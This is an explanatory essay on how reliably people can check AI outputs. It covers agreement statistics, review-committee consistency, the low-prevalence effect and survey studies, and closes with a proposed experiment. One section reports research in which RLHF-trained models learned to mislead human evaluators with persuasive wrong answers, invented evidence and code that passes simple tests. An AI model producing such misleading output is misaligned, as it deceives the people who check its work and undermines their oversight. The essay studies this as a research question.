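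- If the solution claims that another case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator has to confirm that the argument really does carry over.

These rules make the labels more consistent, but some are conventions. A checker who understands that a proof is incomplete could still lose marks for placing the error where the missing case should have appeared instead of in the last step. The rule about similar arguments is also more lenient than the standard in Sun and colleagues' study, where graders were supposed to mark a solution down for skipping a step even if they could easily fill it in.

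The rule about earlier mistakes means that one bad judgement can make many labels wrong. If an annotator wrongly rejects the third step of a ten-step proof, and each step relies on the one before, she will mislabel eight steps. A margin of error that treats the 1,860 labels as independent would therefore be too small.

The three reviews aren't three more independent opinions, because the reviewers were checking labels that somebody else had already assigned, and people often defer to an answer in front of them. The reviews also seem to have been lighter than the original grading, which took 90 minutes per solution. Reviewing took 63 minutes per solution. If that figure covers all three rounds together, each review took about 21 minutes, and grading and reviewing all 200 solutions took 510 hours, which fits Pandit and colleagues' statement that the work took over 500 hours. They don't report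 how often a review changed a label. Having a second person label some of the solutions from scratch would have shown how far the ground truth depended on who labeled first.

### From agreement to accuracy

When no independent key exists, researchers often report how frequently two experts agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which both give the same verdict. Two people tossing coins agree 50% of the time, so a statistic called Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

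κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each person gives each verdict. If both accept 90% of answers, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.17.

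The professionals who graded deliverables for OpenAI's GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time. If each deliverable is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42.

With some further assumptions, agreement also gives an estimate of accuracy. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and each grader finds it with probability *a*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

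*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.71,

which gives *a* = (1 + √0.42) / 2, or about 82%. A majority vote among three such graders, the number that OpenAI assigned to each deliverable, would be right about 92% of the time.

These estimates depend on the graders making their mistakes independently. All the rows below are consistent with 71% agreement:

| | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Accuracy of each grader |
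|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 71% | 0% | 29% | 85.5% |
| Independent mistakes | 68% | 3% | 29% | 82% |
| Many shared mistakes | 45.5% | 25.5% | 29% | 60% |
| Usually wrong together | 20.5% | 50.5% | 29% | 35% |

The graders' rate of agreement firmly establishes only an upper limit on their accuracy. When two graders disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 85.5%. It could be far lower, because they can agree on a wrong answer. Two accountants who both prefer the better-looking budget will agree with each other even if its total is wrong, and a third with the same preference will only add to the majority for the wrong budget.

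GDPval's 71% can also be higher than the share of identical verdicts, because graders could declare a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model's deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the expert's as 0. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie against a win or a loss counts as half agreement. Suppose that in 100 pairs of verdicts, 60 are identical, 22 set a tie against a win or a loss, and 18 are opposites. The agreement is then 60 + 22/2 = 71%, although only 60% of the pairs match.

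Patwardhan and colleagues therefore consider kappa less directly applicable to their data. Ties make little difference to the level of agreement expected by chance on their scale, which rises from 50% to 52% if a fifth of verdicts are ties and the rest split evenly. Lopsided verdicts raise it much more. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work is easier to tell from an expert's, but they preferred GPT-4o's deliverable only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people who picked it at that rate without looking at the work would agree 78% of the time.

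When an experiment scores people's verdicts against an expert panel's, it rewards them for sharing the panel's mistakes. If the panel is right about 82% of the answers, a perfect checker will score only 82%, because she loses a mark wherever the panel was wrong. Someone who makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel will score 100% and seem the better checker. These scores measure agreement with the panel, and they reflect accuracy only to the extent that the panel is accurate.

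### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

Experts can disagree even about proofs, which should be among the easiest things to agree about because each step either follows or doesn't. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether one argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

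The researchers then showed the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason others had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. If they had overlooked a flaw, many would presumably have conceded once they saw it, as some of GPQA's experts did with their own mistakes. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. Anyone using this argument in an experiment would need to choose a standard, and would then mark down many competent mathematicians for applying a different one.

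Disagreement may be much less common for ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to judge. The mathematicians disagreed about whether a visual argument and a computer-assisted one counted as proofs, but regarded both as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid.

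An experimenter could therefore get a more reliable ground truth by using only arguments on which experts agree. But the disputed arguments are often the ones people most need help judging. If experts agree on 80 of 100 arguments, and checkers judge 85% of those correctly but agree with any given expert on only half of the other 20, leaving out the disputed ones raises the checkers' score from 78% to 85%.

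### Two committees for the same paper

Experts have even more room to disagree about whether research is worth publishing, since there may be no right answer. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, measured this disagreement by having two independent committees review the same randomly chosen 10% of submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran the experiment as the conference's program chairs, describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Each committee had its own reviewers and its own area chair, who led the discussion and recommended a decision, and neither committee knew the other existed.

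For the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reviews, the results were:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23.0%, and agreed about the other 77%, so they agreed more often than GDPval's graders. But both committees rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on about 65% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.34, lower than the 0.42 calculated for GDPval.

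Even this figure slightly overstates agreement. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing their reviews, and the experiment counts these as agreements, although neither committee made a final decision on them. Excluding these papers raises the disagreement to 26.6% and lowers kappa to about 0.31.

On average, 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were not accepted by the other. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers for oral presentations or spotlights, the conference's most prominent slots, and only 3 papers were on both lists. This matters for plans to have an AI system generate many research ideas and people pick the best few, because picking a small top group consistently seems to be harder than making a rough cut.

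Few of these disagreements seem to have been about demonstrable mistakes. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw, and only four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected for such a flaw. Many of the other disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might reasonably go the other way, and treating those cases as agreements lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%.

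A separate survey suggests that people who know the work much better than the reviewers also disagree about its merits. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. A verdict that contradicts a single committee's decision may therefore be only a different opinion, and an experiment that scored verdicts against such decisions would count many reasonable judgements as errors.

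Reviewers on the same committee can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the paper. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. An author who saw only one set of reviews would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

Discussion probably contributes to this. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) cites research on ICLR, another machine learning conference, in which disagreement between a paper's reviewers fell by about 9% to 10% after the authors replied. If the reviewers were moving towards the truth, two separate committees should also have moved closer together. At NeurIPS, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 for the initial reviews to 0.586 for the final ones.

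Huang had the same problem when estimating, from public ICLR reviews, how often two committees would disagree. The public scores date from after discussion, so Huang's statistical model treats agreement reached through discussion as if the reviewers had recognised the paper's quality separately. For committees of four, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement, compared with the 26.6% that NeurIPS found among papers that reached a decision. Allowing for some randomness in the final decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%, so discussion may not account for the whole difference. Researchers who want to use agreement as evidence of accuracy should record each person's verdict before discussion starts.

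## Is the gap growing or shrinking?

Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is unknown, because none of the experiments described so far measured both producing and checking at two dates, and no other study appears to have done so by December 2026. People could be getting better at checking as they gain experience with AI, or worse as its mistakes become more convincing.

### What a trend would require

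To show a trend, researchers need at least two measurements made with the same protocol, on comparable people and items. The protocol includes the time limit, the pay, the instructions and the rule for deciding whether a verdict is right.

Comparing studies from different years doesn't meet these requirements. In Schroter and colleagues' 2008 analysis, reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in medical papers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and flagged 10% of its correct assessments. The 14-point difference doesn't show that people improved over those 18 years, because the medical reviewers had to find errors anywhere in a long paper, while the EduPanel experts rated how far they agreed with each of the AI's outputs.

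The measured detection rate also depends on what counts as a detection. The EduPanel experts could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, but they revised only 21% of their ratings when the AI's output contained a planted error. Counting only revisions as detections would have roughly halved the reported detection rate.

### Four things that can move the gap

A change in the measured gap could come from the people, the answers, the tasks or the tools:

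| What changes | Example | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People's skill | Reviewers learn which mistakes a model tends to make | Widens, if solving stays the same |
| The answers shown | A newer model's mistakes are more convincing | Narrows |
| The tasks attempted | People start giving AI harder problems | Either, since difficulty affects both producing and checking |
| The tools allowed | Solvers and checkers both get an AI assistant | Depends on which task it helps more |

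The gap can shrink even when people get better at checking answers, because a new tool may improve their problem solving more. Suppose people solve 40% of problems and judge 80% of answers correctly, and a tool raises these figures to 75% and 88%. The gap falls from 40 points to 13. Researchers should therefore report both scores at each date as well as the difference.

At work, all four often change together. A company that switches to a newer model gets different answers, and may also assign the model harder tasks and give its reviewers better software. GDPval doesn't help separate these effects, because OpenAI reported one average review time for all models instead of a time for each generation.

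### The same skill with fewer errors to find

If a newer model makes fewer mistakes, a checker's results will change even if her skill doesn't. Suppose she always detects 80% of wrong answers and flags 17% of right ones, about the same rates as Sun and colleagues' graders. She checks 1,000 answers from an old model that is wrong 40% of the time, then 1,000 from a new model that is wrong 5% of the time:

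| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she flags | 320 | 40 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 80 | 10 |
| Right answers she flags | 102 | 162 |
| Right answers she accepts | 498 | 788 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 14% | 1% |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 76% | 20% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 82% | 83% |

Her detection rate and false alarm rate haven't changed, so her d′ is about 1.8 for both models. Yet her checking might seem much better to someone who uses the answers she accepts, and much worse to someone who has to redo the answers she flags, since four out of five of those are now fine.

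Her checking is less useful with the new model. Accepting every answer would be right 60% of the time with the old model, so her verdicts are a big improvement. With the new model, it would be right 95% of the time, 12 points more often than her verdicts are. She still catches 40 of the 50 errors, but her checking is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

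Each error also takes longer to find. If she spends five minutes on every answer, she catches an error every 16 minutes with the old model and every 125 minutes with the new one. The time ratio doesn't show this, because the time per answer is the same.

### When errors become rare

The example assumes that people check just as well when there is little to find. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, suggests that they may not. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

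In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People needed much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Their cut-off shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, although small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Their sensitivity did not clearly change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners than for novices.

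If the checker in the example reacted the same way, she might detect only 60% of the new model's wrong answers. With d′ still at 1.8, her false alarm rate would fall to about 6%. She would then miss 20 errors instead of 10, but the share of her verdicts that were right would rise from 83% to 92%. A manager who tracked only her accuracy would think she had improved.

When targets were rare, Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward reporting no target if people learned after each image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Without feedback, people sorting items one at a time can shift the other way, counting more borderline items as part of a category as it becomes rarer. Graders who rarely see a serious error and never learn the right answers might similarly begin to mark down trivial faults. Reviewing written answers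 could produce either shift, and results from X-rays and arrays of letters don't show which is more likely.

Planting extra errors can make people more alert, but it also changes what an experiment measures. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the displays contained one. The students found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets and feedback, or put a block of them in the middle. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the extra displays. Planting arithmetic slips may therefore help people find arithmetic slips but not notice when a premise is missing. An experimenter measuring a trend should plant the same kinds of error, in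 the same proportion, at every date.

### Three surveys of people using AI

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents respectively. Each wave had the same four problems, and respondents could use ChatGPT. The easiest problem was to find 20% of 150, and the hardest was to maximise profit under several constraints.

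| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all problems | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |
| Say they can solve difficult problems | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Say they can check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Say they can solve complex problems | 70.0% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Say they can check answers to complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

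Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in working with AI has moved from finding solutions to verifying them. Their study can't establish this, because it measured only respondents' self-reported confidence, not their ability to check an answer. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that future research could ask people to find errors in deliberately flawed AI solutions.

Reported confidence doesn't show a growing problem specific to checking either. Between the first and third waves, confidence in checking answers to difficult problems fell by about 18 points, and confidence in solving them fell by about 17. For complex problems, both fell by about 6 points. When respondents judged the hardest of the four problems specifically, the share who thought they could prove their answer correct rose from 66.7% to 80.0%.

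There is also no good evidence that accuracy changed. The 2.7-point drop between the first and third waves has a 95% interval of roughly −16 to +11 points, even assuming every answer is independent. The small rise in the second wave probably reflects which questions people answered, since 31 people answered the easiest problem and only 15 answered the hardest. Giving each problem equal weight turns the rise into a fall of about 3 points.

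Some respondents also left between waves and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. Those who stayed had seen the problems before. Use of ChatGPT on the hardest problem rose from 41% to 64%, and ChatGPT itself may have changed. Any of these could have raised or lowered the scores without a change in anyone's skill.

Accuracy on the hardest problem in the third wave is 47.8% (11 of 23 people) in one table but 13.0% in another, which would be 3 of 23. The lower figure would reduce overall accuracy in that wave to about 63%. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), the team's earlier report on the third wave, used the lower figure for its most striking result, a gap of 80.8 points between how often people believed their answers on that problem were right and how often they were. Using 47.8% instead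 reduces the gap to 46 points.

### Checking answers before and after a model learns to please

An older experiment isolates the effect of the answers shown much better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. This team's lead author, Jiaxin Wen, is not the Wen who led the experiments on critiques.)

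The researchers hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students to judge computer programs. Each answer about a passage consisted of one of two options and an argument for it, and people had three minutes to decide which option was right. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups judged output from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and no one saw the same question twice.

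For the reading questions, the model trained on predictions of human judgements. One version learned from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from people's general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

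| Task and training | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training made the models' output more convincing but hardly more accurate. In one of the reading conditions, people's judgments were less accurate than random guessing. People weren't trying less hard when they checked output from after the training. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the programs from after it.

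People's comments and test cases suggest how the models misled them. Before the training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a student tried. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all the student's tests, and their code was harder to read. The reading model invented evidence both before and after the training, but what it invented afterwards was more persuasive. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for correct answers, approval of wrong answers rose much less.

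The fall in checking accuracy came from the answers, since the people, tasks and tools stayed the same. Wen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could answer the questions or write the programs themselves, so the size of the accuracy gap is unknown, and people may not have been better at checking at all. But people's ability to answer alone doesn't depend on which model's answers they would otherwise have checked, so the gap would have fallen by as much as checking accuracy did, between 7 and 16 points.

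### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since examined the code and questioned whether the training was realistic (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). They found that the code cut the reading passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The system that scored the model's arguments never saw the passage. Under these conditions, the model could learn only to sound right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

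The critics repeated the training in one of the reading conditions, with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the score the model was trained to maximise rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or test the changes in the other two conditions.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting off long texts is common in training and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second argument is reasonable for raters who read none of the passage, but the people in the experiment had the passage and three minutes to consult it.

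The human results hold despite the critique, because people did get worse at judging the answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. The critique does weaken the claim that ordinary training would have the same effect, although the critics agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still treats the experiment as the closest earlier result to its own work. Nobody appears to have repeated the human part with newer models, and the original models are far weaker than today's.

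### The smallest study that would measure a change

The closest thing to a repeated measurement from 2026 is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, which tracks how harshly the same people rate answers over time. They vote on Arena, a website that reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Many of the models were fixed versions, so changes in the models can't explain harsher votes on them. The paper attributes complaints about declining AI to people's rising standards. But the votes aren't checked against an answer key, so they can't show whether people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

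A study that could show this need not be very large:

1. Choose about 60 unpublished problems that current models sometimes get wrong, and have experts confirm the answer key. For each, store one right and one wrong answer from a current model.
2. Recruit 160 people. Each solves four problems and checks stored answers to four others, two of them wrong. Rotate the problems between tasks, as in a Latin square.
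3. A year later, recruit 320 new people from the same source, using the same screening, and assign them at random to two equal groups.
4. Have the first group repeat the original experiment with the stored answers. Have the second do the same with a newer model's answers to the same problems, still half of them wrong.

Comparing how well people check the stored answers at the two dates would show whether people had changed. At the later date, comparing the group that checks stored answers with the group that checks newer ones would show the effect of the newer answers. The tasks and tools would stay the same throughout. New people would take part at the second date so that no one remembers the problems, and half the answers would always be wrong so that a change in the error rate couldn't affect the result.

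Each group would provide 640 responses for solving and 640 for checking. If people solve 60% of the problems and judge 80% of the answers correctly, the standard error of a change in the gap is about

√(2 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 640) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points, treating the responses as independent. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change. Detecting a 5-point change as reliably would take four times as many people. At three minutes per item, the smaller version needs about 190 hours of participants' time, not much more than the 150 hours of human evaluation in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

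The hardest part may be finding enough mistakes by the newer model. If it fails on only a few of the problems, those are probably unusual, and comparing its mistakes on them with the old model's mistakes on all 60 would confuse a change in the answers with a change in the problems. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how often people approved wrong answers, using only questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. A new study could do the same, but it would need to start with harder problems or more of them.

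This design also can't show how well people check when errors are rare. Half the answers are wrong, so each group's 640 checks include 320 verdicts on wrong answers. If only 5% were wrong, collecting as many would take 6,400 checks. Two dates can show only that the gap has changed, and researchers would need a third to see whether the change was continuing.
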